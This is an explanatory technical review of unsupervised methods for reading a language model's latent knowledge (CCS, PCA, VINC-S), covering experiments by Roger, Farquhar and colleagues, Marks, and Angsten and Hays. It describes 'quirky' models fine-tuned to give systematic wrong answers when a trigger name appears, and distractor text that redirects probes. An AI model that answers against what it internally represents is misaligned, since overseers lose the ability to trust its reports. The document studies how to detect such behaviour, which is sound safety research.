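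All four terms are quadratic in θ, so their weighted sum has the form θᵀAθ for some symmetric matrix A. To maximise it over directions of length 1, EleutherAI sets the derivative of θᵀAθ − η(θᵀθ − 1) to zero, where η is a multiplier that enforces the length. This gives

Aθ = ηθ

The solutions are the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A only scales or reverses. For each of them, θᵀAθ equals η, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest η, which standard software can compute directly. Unlike CCS, whose result depends on its random starts, VINC-S has one best direction for a given dataset, up to sign, unless there is an exact tie for the largest η.

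In *CCS-Lib*, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) describe a Python package that implements CCS, VINC and supervised probes, with VINC as the default. They report that VINC trains faster than CCS but don't claim that it is more accurate. The package also speeds up CCS with a different optimiser and adds an adjustable scale and offset to handle the sign choice.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on a benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built it by fine-tuning models released in 2023 on 12 tasks, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains Bob's name. The main test trains a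 probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's own answers are unreliable.

Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for PCA on pair differences. EleutherAI considered these effects small and called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The benchmark may also suit the method poorly, because the probes read activations at the answer token, whereas the fine-tuning had only shaped the models' behaviour up to the end of the prompt.

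EleutherAI had suspected that the variance term would be useless because nothing about truth requires it, but it turned out to be important. Negative covariance, the term that represents consistency, made the probes worse on average across layers. All the best settings included variance and left out negative covariance.

EleutherAI didn't compare VINC-S with CCS, but Mallen and colleagues had compared CCS with PCA on the same benchmark. They used one selected layer for each probe, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. Their floor was an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors, and their ceiling was 0.87, from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Overall, CCS and PCA each recovered 54% of the gap, but PCA did better on addition (92% to 73%) and CCS on sentiment (93% to 82%). When the researchers trained on all the examples, including Bob's,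 PCA recovered 36% and CCS 15%.

### Pairs or consistency

The algebra can be read in two ways. The pairs may organise the information so well that any sensible learner succeeds, and the product term in PCA is a by-product. Or consistency may explain every success, and the pairs matter because they make consistency measurable. Fry and colleagues favour the first reading. They found that several losses gave similar accuracy and concluded that the exact formula isn't essential, because the data already provides the displacement between the two texts.

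The two readings overlap more than they seem to, because subtracting the "no" score from the "yes" score automatically produces the product term. Comparing CCS with PCA therefore tests an explicit consistency loss against a simple subtraction, and does not test the effect of removing consistency altogether.

A better test keeps the pairs and changes the weight on consistency, as both VINC-S and the MD loss do. The VINC-S results count against the consistency reading, because the probes did slightly better without the negative covariance term, when training doesn't depend on which "yes" text belongs with which "no" text. However, the pairs still mattered when the probes answered questions. EleutherAI subtracted the two scores at that stage, and reports that this step is often necessary for good performance.

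Fry and colleagues' data is further evidence that the accuracy comes from the pairs. For film reviews on DeBERTa, CCS reached 95.5% and PCA 95.0%, yet their directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of only 0.06. This suggests that the pair differences contain the answer along many directions and that a learner needs to find only one of them. The low similarity probably overstates the difference between the methods a little, because weights along directions in which the activations barely vary can change the angle without changing the answers.

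But a sensible learner can still fail on some datasets. With the same DeBERTa activations, CCS got 50.0% on AG-News and PCA got 82.5%. On Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, CCS beat PCA by 17 points. The choice of learner matters little when truth dominates the pair differences, as it seems to for film reviews, but it can greatly affect accuracy when something else competes with truth. Averages over datasets hide this because the gains and losses partly cancel.

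## Untrained probes and repeated searches on the same pairs

If pair differences contain the answer along many directions, a probe should often do well without any training. Fabien Roger tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* in March 2023, two months before Emmons published his argument. Roger measured the accuracy of untrained CCS probes, then trained CCS twenty times in a row, blocking every direction that earlier runs had found.

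### The setup

Roger used two of the original six models. UnifiedQA (2020) has 11 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on question-answering tasks much like those in the test. GPT-J (2021) learned only to predict the next token. He used the same activations as the original paper and a modified version of its code. He warned that the released versions of the code contained major bugs.

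For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and he ran every experiment with ten random seeds. The 90% rule ensures that the activations contain the answer, but it also selects datasets on which the answer is easy to read. Supervised probes on GPT-J averaged 78.1% in the original paper, so he must have excluded some of the ten datasets for that model.

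One early result favoured CCS. A single probe that Roger trained on all of a model's remaining datasets was nearly as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. CCS was therefore finding something the datasets share, though Roger didn't know whether it corresponded to the model's beliefs.

### Probes with random weights

Roger found that random probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets. CCS and supervised probes still did better than lucky random probes would.

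The sign choice explains only part of this. A random probe is equally likely to have direction θ or −θ, and the two give opposite answers to every question. Without the sign choice, random probes would therefore average 50% however well the model represented truth. An average of 75% with the sign choice means that, before the sign is chosen, their accuracy differs from 50% by an average of 25 points.

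Useless probes would score much closer to 50%. Suppose a probe's answers are no better than coin flips on 400 test questions, the usual number in the original paper. Its accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400, or 2.5 points. Its average distance from 50% is about 2 points, so the sign choice would raise the average accuracy to about 52%. Applying the sign choice to noise could therefore account for about 2 of the 25 points that random probes gained, while the other 23 require activations that separate the questions.

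A simplified model gives an idea of how strong that separation must be. Suppose the pair differences form two equal groups, one for questions whose answer is "yes" and one for "no", and all other variation is spread over many directions. Let r be the share of the total variance that comes from the gap between the groups. Along a random direction, the distance from zero to a group's centre, divided by the spread within the group, is then √(r/(1 − r)) times the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Averaging over all directions gives

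expected accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

| Share of variance from the correct answer | Expected accuracy of a random probe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this model, an average of 75% means that the correct answer accounts for half the variation in the pair differences. This figure is only a rough guide for real activations, where a few directions often carry much of the variation. But if the correct answer's true share is anywhere near half, PCA would almost certainly detect it, which would help explain why PCA, BSS and CCS get similar results on easy datasets.

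Collin Burns, the CCS paper's first author, responded in a comment on the post that he took the random probes as further evidence that accurate directions are salient. He wasn't surprised to see this result for UnifiedQA or for the easiest datasets, such as film reviews, but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. He recalled once trying random directions in a narrow setting and getting close to chance accuracy.

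Burns also objected to Roger's statement that CCS beats random probes "not by a huge margin". Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%, a fivefold reduction. The objection is fair, and it shows that choosing a direction carefully greatly improves accuracy even on easy datasets. It doesn't show that the consistency loss is the reason, because the comparison is between searching and not searching, and Roger didn't run PCA or any other unsupervised search on the same activations.

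Burns agreed that future work should compare against random probes instead of 50% accuracy, and later researchers did. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses an untrained CCS probe as its lower baseline. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which Roger co-authored, still uses random probes as a baseline for CCS and PCA, on Llama 3.1 models from 2024.

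### Twenty orthogonal probes

The second experiment tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. The first probe is ordinary CCS, and each later probe, up to the twentieth, must be orthogonal (perpendicular) to all the earlier ones. Roger calls this procedure Recursive CCS and credits the idea to Nora Belrose.

When Roger trained each probe on all datasets combined, accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where blocking the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these probes were often good probes too. If each of the twenty directions can be in or out of a combination, there are about a million combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits of information. Burns had hoped that a model would have few truth-like features and that a small number of bits would be enough to pick out its beliefs.

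When Roger trained CCS on a single dataset with ten different seeds, it found roughly the same direction each time, at least where its accuracy was high. He considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 large for UnifiedQA, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions. Two random directions in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. So the loss favours one region of the space, but CCS does almost as well when it is made to search elsewhere.

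Roger overstated the difference between the orthogonal probes when he said they use "completely different information". Alex Mennen, another commenter, imagined activations in which every number is the same quantity plus a little independent noise. Probes that each read a different number would be orthogonal, and each would measure that quantity well, but they would all use nearly the same information. Orthogonal probes give independent readings only if the activations vary independently.

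Burns also argued that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, a great many boundaries can separate them. He would treat the twenty probes as equivalent if they sorted the questions in roughly the same way.

Roger didn't report how often the probes agreed, but their accuracy implies a minimum rate of agreement. A probe that is 92% accurate and one that is 91% accurate are wrong on 8% and 9% of the questions. Because each question has only two possible answers, they can disagree on at most 17% of them and must agree on at least 83%. This supports Burns for these datasets. It doesn't show whether the probes would still agree on questions where the truth differs from, say, what most people believe, because a probe could score well on ordinary benchmark questions by tracking either one.

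### Removing the difference in means

A third experiment seems to contradict the second. Roger used the labels to compute the difference in means between the normalised activations of true and false statements. He scaled it to a direction Δ of length 1 and removed that direction from every activation x:

x̂ = x − (xᵀΔ)Δ

After this, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Removing one direction had left no information a linear probe could use, whereas removing the CCS direction lowered accuracy by about one point.

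An example similar to one Roger gave in the comments shows how both results can be true. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1).

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| First number removed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Difference in means removed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A probe that reads only the first number is perfectly accurate, so training would not push it towards the diagonal. After the first number is removed, a second probe can read the other one. The difference in means lies along the diagonal, so removing it removes both numbers. Mennen pointed out that leaving information behind in such a case is not a failure of CCS, because it wasn't trained to remove information. Supervised probes appear to have the same limitation, since Roger found that logistic regression left about as much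 information behind as CCS.

Burns thought the result suggested that there is only one truth-like feature. He proposed finding its direction without labels by sorting the statements using CCS's answers and taking the difference in means between the two groups. But a third commenter got the same collapse on artificial data with two separate predictive features, which suggests that the result comes mostly from linear algebra. Subtracting Δ gives the true and false groups the same mean, and a linear probe can then usually do little to separate them. Roger agreed that this wasn't specific to language models, though he noted that outliers can produce exceptions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model has only one truth feature, but it explains why twenty probes could succeed.

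### Accurate probes with a high loss

Roger also checked whether trained probes have the property that CCS trains them for. He compared their loss with 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. (The best constant answer is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence term only rewards probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that also rewards probabilities near 1.) A probe with a loss above 0.2 does worse on its own training objective than one that ignores the text.

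Trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on test data, even though their accuracy was high. Burns confirmed to Roger that the figure in the original paper, which showed clearly separated outputs for true and false answers, used training data. When Roger redrew it for UnifiedQA on COPA, the test data had an extra cluster of averages around 0.5, which came from pairs where the probe classified both texts as true or both as false.

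Such a probe can still get the answer right. If it gives the "yes" text a probability of 0.99 and the "no" text 0.90, the consistency loss is (0.99 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.79 and the confidence loss is 0.90² = 0.81. The total is about 1.60, eight times the yardstick. But the averaged answer is 0.5 × (0.99 + 0.10) = 0.545, which counts as "yes". Roger found that the probes usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so most of these narrow decisions were correct.

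A probe can have a high loss and still be fairly accurate, because its answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, while the consistency part of the loss depends on their sum. A probe that has overfitted its training pairs can get the sum badly wrong on new pairs but still get the difference mostly right. Roger's probes had overfitted severely despite a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the test loss became much worse, but accuracy dropped only somewhat.

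The probes' outputs on new questions are neither consistent nor confident, so their accuracy on those questions can't come from these properties. The loss may still have helped during training by moving the weights towards a useful part of the activation space, which is how Roger explains the accuracy. But the results for PCA and BSS suggest that a different objective could have the same effect.

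Burns replied that he cared more about accuracy than loss, and that the split between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method. Anyone who wants answers to new questions can add them to the training data, because the method needs no labels. Doing so would probably lower the loss on those questions, but a low loss on pairs used for training is weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

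### How much of this comes from the pairs

Every probe in these experiments used contrast pairs. The results show that on easy datasets the pair differences contain the answer along so many directions that the choice of loss can't matter much. They don't show how much the pairs contributed to this, because Roger didn't run random probes on single statements to compare with his 75%. Pairs should help, since cancelling topic and style should increase the answer's share of the variance. If truth made up 1% of the variance among single statements and 50% among pair differences, the simplified model above would predict that the accuracy of random probes rises from 53% to 75%.

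The closest substitute comes from Mallen and colleagues, who tried ten million random probes on their fine-tuned models. These probes read the last token of the prompt, before any answer, so they used no contrast pairs. The researchers chose each probe's sign on Alice's easy questions and tested the probe on Bob's hard ones. They found that directions that separated true from false reasonably well were "somewhat common", so contrast pairs can't be the only reason that random probes succeed. But the researchers had fine-tuned these models on the tasks they tested, and the probes read the point where the model was about to answer, so the answer was probably unusually prominent there.

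In one experiment, Roger altered the pairs by adding the same words after both answers. This made no difference on UnifiedQA. On the last layer of GPT-J, a full stop was harmless, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. Supervised probes were as accurate as before, so the activations still contained the information. CCS was more accurate with these endings when Roger read the activations eight layers earlier. He suspected that the last layer of GPT-J mostly keeps information used to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the answer after such an ending. Even with opposite answers in the two texts, CCS succeeded only if the difference between them was prominent at the token and layer where the probe read the activations.

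## Distracting text that redirects every method

Roger added the same words to every question. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added text that varied between questions and was unrelated to the right answers. CCS, PCA and a third unsupervised method then often detected the added text rather than the right answers. Their paper also contains two proofs that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no property.

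### Two theorems about the loss

On its own, the property "about animals" doesn't flip between the two texts of a pair, so the CCS loss penalises it. The first theorem avoids the penalty by combining the property with the answer.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example 1 to questions about animals and 0 to all others. Define a probe that gives each question's "yes" text probability h and its "no" text probability 1 − h.

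| Text | A probe for truth | The probe built from "about animals" |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes. | 1 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No. | 0 | 0 |
| Is 2+2=4? Yes. | 1 | 0 |
| Is 2+2=4? No. | 0 | 1 |

Both probes give the two texts of each pair opposite verdicts with full confidence. Putting h into the formulas shows that this works for any rule:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

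averaged answer = 0.5·(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. No probe can have a loss below zero, so this one is optimal, and its answer to every question is simply h. A set of 1,000 questions allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and every one of them ties with truth. (A real probe can only approach a loss of zero, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1.)

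The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that reports the property instead. To build it, keep both probabilities on questions where the first probe's answer already matches the property, and replace each p with 1 − p on the others. This reverses the answer on those questions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for instance, become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum moves from 1.1 to 0.9, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, so the theorem uses the corrected version:

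confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Replacing each p with 1 − p only reorders these four numbers, so the smallest one stays the same.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that both theorems leave two questions open. The first is whether a linear probe can express the probe that each theorem describes. For "about animals", it could do so only if the activations along some direction had one sign for animal questions answered "yes" and other questions answered "no", and the opposite sign for the remaining texts. The second is whether training would find that direction. Farquhar and colleagues write that this depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and that nothing about these guarantees the desired result.

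The first limit matters less on small training sets, because a linear probe with more weights than training texts can usually fit any evenly split property of those texts, although it may fail on new questions. The theorems therefore refute the argument that a low loss is evidence of truth, but they don't rule out that CCS usually finds truth in practice, which is a question for experiments.

### Models and methods

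The researchers used three models:

- T5-11B (2020), which Burns and colleagues had also tested
- T5-FLAN-XXL (2022), a version of T5-11B with further training in following instructions
- Chinchilla (2022), a model with 70 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text

They read the last token's activation, from the encoder's output for the two T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 for Chinchilla. They compared CCS with PCA and k-means, both applied to the pair differences. K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups, here two, by repeatedly moving each group's centre until every point belongs to the group whose centre is nearest. They used random probes as the lower baseline and logistic regression as the upper one.

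Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 runs, so readers can see when CCS finds different things from different starting weights. Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

Logistic regression worked well in all the experiments, which suggests that the answers were still in the activations when the unsupervised methods missed them. But the paper reports the accuracy of logistic regression on the training data, and a probe with many weights can score well on data it was trained on without learning anything that generalises.

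### A random word and two kinds of opinion

The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a review, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. They scored each probe twice, once against the sentiment and once against the added word.

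The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" followed the review, with the opinion chosen at random. The text ended with a speaker's verdict of "positive" or "negative". Alice's opinion was again the same in both texts.

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from the DBpedia dataset. Three worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. The researchers chose the sign using only the other half, to see whether a probe got the company questions systematically wrong.

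The table shows what the unsupervised methods found on Chinchilla.

| Added text | Dataset | PCA and k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | IMDb | The added word | The added word on many seeds |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | DBpedia | The correct topic | The correct topic on some seeds, the added word on others |
| Alice's stated opinion | IMDb | Her opinion | Her opinion |
| Alice's implied opinion | DBpedia, companies | The correct topic | Her answer on almost half of the seeds |

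In the first row, all three methods fell from high accuracy on sentiment to 50%, while many CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations still showed some grouping by sentiment, but grouping by the added word was more prominent. On DBpedia, by contrast, the correct choice lay along the top principal component and the added word along the second, so PCA got the topic right.

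The position of the word probably matters. "Banana" and "Shed" came at the end of the text, so the probes read the activations at the added word. Roger's extra words, also at the end, had hurt CCS on GPT-J. Position can't be the whole explanation, because PCA and k-means still found the topic on DBpedia with "Banana" and "Shed" at the end. It also doesn't explain the effect of Alice's stated opinion, which came before the answer.

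The results for Alice are harder to interpret as failures to find truth. In the second experiment, the prompt says that everyone copies her, so the next speaker's verdict will most likely agree with hers. In the third, the text ends with what Alice says rather than a claim about the topic. If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, a text in which she does so is an accurate report of her behaviour. A probe that follows her answers might therefore be tracking a kind of truth that the researchers didn't score.

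Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes in the second experiment may not represent Alice's opinion, because they would get the same score by detecting whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the one earlier in the text.

The other models showed a similar pattern with some exceptions. On T5-11B, the methods usually followed the added word or Alice's stated opinion on film reviews and on BoolQ, though with lower accuracy. With the random words on DBpedia, all the unsupervised methods stayed near chance. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant. With "Banana" and "Shed", the unsupervised methods could still recover the answers, although some CCS seeds found the words instead. One statement of Alice's opinion redirected the methods on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The researchers suspect that instruction training made T5-FLAN-XXL more resistant. They tested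 only one such model, so the result is weak evidence about the far more heavily trained assistants released since.

The implied opinion had no clear effect on either T5 model. On T5-11B, CCS was only about 60% accurate on topics other than companies, with or without Alice's bias. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the methods were accurate in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because a second visible grouping separated companies from other topics and could have been the larger one.

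### Instructions that change the result

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and added no competing answer. They tested three prompts. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith.

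On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. Because the literal prompt also helped, the improvement did not depend on mentioning a professor. Results on the other models were less systematic, and most methods stayed near chance on T5-11B.

Farquhar and colleagues call these prompt details irrelevant and argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't be sensitive to them. Whether an instruction to avoid myths is irrelevant is debatable, because it could change how the model evaluates an answer. The instruction is identical in every text, so normalisation removes its direct effect on the activations, and it can improve the probes only by changing how the model represents the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the text affects how prominently the model represents truth,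 but weaker evidence that the methods detect something other than knowledge.

### How often CCS and PCA agree

The fifth experiment compared the individual predictions of CCS and PCA. Two methods can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right, so the near-tie in accuracy that Emmons pointed out doesn't show that CCS and PCA do the same thing. The researchers calculated how often the two methods gave the same answer, averaged over 10 CCS seeds. They left out k-means because it had performed similarly to PCA throughout.

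They compared this with the agreement expected from two independent methods of the same accuracy. Two methods agree on a yes-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For accuracies of 90% and 80%, this gives 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. The actual agreement could be anywhere from 70%, if the two methods never erred on the same question, to 90%, if the less accurate method erred on every question that the better one got wrong.

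In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods would. The paper concludes that the consistency condition "does not do much" and states in a footnote that its experiments largely agree with Emmons.

Independence is a weak baseline, though, because two methods that use the same activations tend to fail on the same hard questions even if they rely on different features. Comparing with the agreement between two CCS seeds, or between CCS and a supervised probe, would be more informative. High agreement could also partly come from the product term in PCA's own objective, although Farquhar and colleagues write that PCA ignores consistency entirely.

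Results from Chinchilla's layers support Emmons more directly. With the default prompts, PCA and k-means did at least as well as CCS across layers, and at layer 30 they also varied less between seeds.

### Why the added word doesn't cancel

The Banana result seems to contradict how contrast pairs work. The word is in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel in the pair difference, and a probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high CCS loss. The researcher Sam Marks raised this objection when the DeepMind team presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety.

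Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the probes were detecting a combination of the added word and the answer. Logicians call it an exclusive or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a model has one number for the answer, one for the added word and one for their combination:

| End of the text | Answer | Added word | Combination | After normalisation |
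|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 | (0, −1, 1) |

Separate normalisation removes the answer and the subtraction removes the added word, but neither removes the combination of the two. The pair difference is (0, 0, 2) for every Banana review and (0, 0, −2) for every Shed review, so its sign identifies the word. The first theorem constructs a probe that uses only the third number. This probe gives the two texts of each pair equal and opposite scores, which satisfies the CCS loss.

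Truth has the same structure. Whether "the sentiment is positive" is true depends on a combination of the review's sentiment and the proposed answer. Shah pointed out that this makes the problem hard to fix with more normalisation, because removing all such combinations would remove truth as well. (Laurito and colleagues later proposed a remedy, cluster normalisation, which subtracts means within groups of similar activations.)

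The explanation requires the model to store the combination along a separate direction. This is plausible for Alice's stated opinion, because a language model has obvious uses for detecting that a word matches an earlier one. It is less clear why a model would combine "Banana" with "positive". Shah suggested that storing such combinations might be useful in general, because having two features and their XOR lets later layers compute any yes-or-no function of the two with a linear probe. He said the team had seen this structure in plots that weren't in the paper, but he couldn't recall whether they showed Banana and Shed.

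Marks (2024) found this so implausible that he set out to disprove it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* He used the 2023 model Llama-2-13B and statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained supervised linear probes on the activations at the final full stop and tested them on a fifth of the statements.

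The probes could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". Marks could think of no reason for a model to compute this. He got the same result when he ended random text with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". In another test, he subtracted separate means from the statements with and without "not", much as CCS does with "yes" and "no". The probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect whether a statement had exactly one of the two features.

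Marks also checked whether the combinations were a side effect of having so many dimensions. He shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the distribution of their values. The probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately. On the combination, they did no better than the 75% that a probe can get by answering "yes" whenever at least one of the two words is present. Training must have produced the combination, although Marks was unsure why. His preferred guess was that a probe can assemble it from many weak signals that the model computes for other purposes. Another researcher suggested that the model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can detect this systematic difference.

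These results make Shah's explanation plausible, but they don't confirm it for Chinchilla. Marks used labels to find the combinations, while CCS and PCA must find them without labels. The combination in his data was also much less prominent than the separate features: "not" and "Alice" were visible along the first and third principal components, while their combination only began to appear from about the sixth. However, taking the difference within a pair largely removes the separate features, leaving the combination alongside other features that flip with the answer, including truth. CCS and PCA could therefore pick out the combination even if it was small in the original activations.

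### What the text of the pairs controls

The Banana experiment on film reviews comes close to the comparison needed for Emmons's argument. Changing the method on the default prompts made little difference, but adding one word to the pairs reduced all three unsupervised methods from high accuracy to chance. This supports the claim that the pairs influence what a probe finds more than the loss does, but it also limits that claim, because the altered pairs still contained opposite answers. Opposite answers lead to accurate probes only when truth is the most prominent feature that flips with them. The salience that Burns and colleagues attributed to truth evidently depends on what else is in the text.

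The experiments refute the claim that consistency singles out truth, though they don't show that consistency is unimportant. The combination of "Banana" and "positive" is as consistent as truth, so a search for consistent features could find either one. The implied-opinion experiment shows this best. All 50 CCS probes used the same pairs and reached the same loss, differing only in their starting weights, yet almost half tracked Alice's opinion of companies while the others tracked the correct topic. PCA and k-means also tracked the correct topic, so the choice of method did matter there, and CCS was less reliable.

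Combined features may also have contributed to the accuracy in the original experiments. Marks points out that a probe could do well on film reviews by combining the presence of a word like "awesome" with the answer "positive", without the model needing to judge whether the whole statement is true. That could be one reason film reviews are among the easiest datasets for CCS, though he didn't test this on the models from those experiments.

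It is less clear how often such distractions occur without a researcher adding them. The DeepMind team also looked for CCS probes that had picked up other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The team still thinks the problem is likely to arise, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many groups believe, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. If so, Burns's plan to pick the model's beliefs out of a short list of features would be harder. Vikrant Varma, who presented the work of Farquhar and colleagues in a July 2024 talk, suggested looking for differences in how models represent truth and other consistent features.

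Distractions could also have more effect in real data, where truth may be less prominent. The experiments used equal numbers of each correct answer, but Canavan and colleagues note that someone searching for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. If the correct answer is "yes" for a share q of the questions, the variance that truth contributes to the pair differences is proportional to q(1 − q). At 10% "yes", this variance is 36% of its value with balanced answers. PCA would then find a distraction that splits the questions evenly, instead of truth, if the distraction had more than 60% of truth's strength in each activation.

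## What happens when the pairs are built differently

The DeepMind team added text to the pairs. Other researchers have changed the mix of correct answers, the wording of the two texts, the normalisation, or the context before the question. If accuracy depends mainly on the pairs, changes like these should raise or lower the accuracy of CCS and PCA together. If the accuracy of only one method changes, the learner matters too.

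### More questions with one answer than the other

A contrast pair always contains one true text and one false text, so a set of pairs has equal numbers of each. The set can still be unbalanced if "yes" is the correct answer to most or few of the questions. Tom Angsten and Ami Hays set out to replicate the original paper and noticed that all its datasets were balanced in this respect. They tested other mixtures and published the results in August 2023 as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

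They used some of the original models (2019 to 2021) and datasets, and removed questions with one of the two answers to create the imbalance they wanted. On IMDb film reviews, both the accuracy and the AUROC of CCS fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one text implies another, they fell considerably only at 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets. The smaller amount of training data probably isn't the main reason for the falls, because CCS needs little.

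Angsten and Hays blame separate normalisation. Let q be the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and suppose that every true text scores 1 along the truth direction and every false text scores −1. The "yes" texts then have a mean score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and the "no" texts have a mean of 1 − 2q. With balanced answers, both means are zero. At q = 0.9 they are 0.8 and −0.8, so subtracting them removes much of the truth signal along with the effect of the words "yes" and "no".

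| Correct answer | Share of questions | "Yes" score, before and after | "No" score, before and after | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 1 → 0.2 | −1 → −0.2 | 0.4 |
| No | 10% | −1 → −1.8 | 1 → 1.8 | −3.6 |

For any q, the pair difference is 4(1 − q) when "yes" is correct and −4q when "no" is correct. These average to zero, so the variance is

q·[4(1 − q)]² + (1 − q)·(4q)² = 16q(1 − q)

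This is 4 at q = 0.5, 1.44 at q = 0.9 and 0 at q = 1. When every answer is "yes", every text that ends in "yes" is true and every text that ends in "no" is false, so normalisation can't remove the difference between the two words without also removing the difference between true and false.

In the table, the pair differences still have the correct signs, so a probe that used the truth direction would make no mistakes. But the differences for 90% of the questions are now close to zero, where a small variation can change their signs. Suppose the strength of truth is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At q = 0.9, the answer flips for every "yes" question with a strength below 0.8, or about a quarter of the "yes" questions.

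| Share of "yes" answers | Variance if truth always scores ±1 | Accuracy along the truth direction if its strength varies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 3.36 | 98% |
| 80% | 2.56 | 93% |
| 90% | 1.44 | 77% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

At 90%, the probe does worse than a rule that always answers "yes". The CCS loss doesn't penalize the wrong answers in flipped pairs, because the two scores in each pair are still equal and opposite, and therefore consistent.

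This model probably understates the damage. Along a fixed direction, normalisation shifts all pair differences by the same amount, which moves questions across the boundary but doesn't change their order. If the AUROC is computed from the pair differences, a shift alone would leave it unchanged. Angsten and Hays found that the AUROC fell too, which suggests that CCS also learned a worse direction.

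They argue that the problem affects every method based on contrast pairs, but their plots show only CCS. Based on the algebra, CCS and PCA should both suffer, though not necessarily at the same rate. PCA depends directly on variance, and a competing feature can have more variance than truth well before the answers become completely one-sided. CCS can partly compensate for small scores by using larger weights. For example, multiplying scores of 0.2 and −0.2 by 20 gives 4 and −4, which the sigmoid turns into confident probabilities. The two methods are certain to fail together only near complete imbalance, where normalisation removes most of the truth signal.

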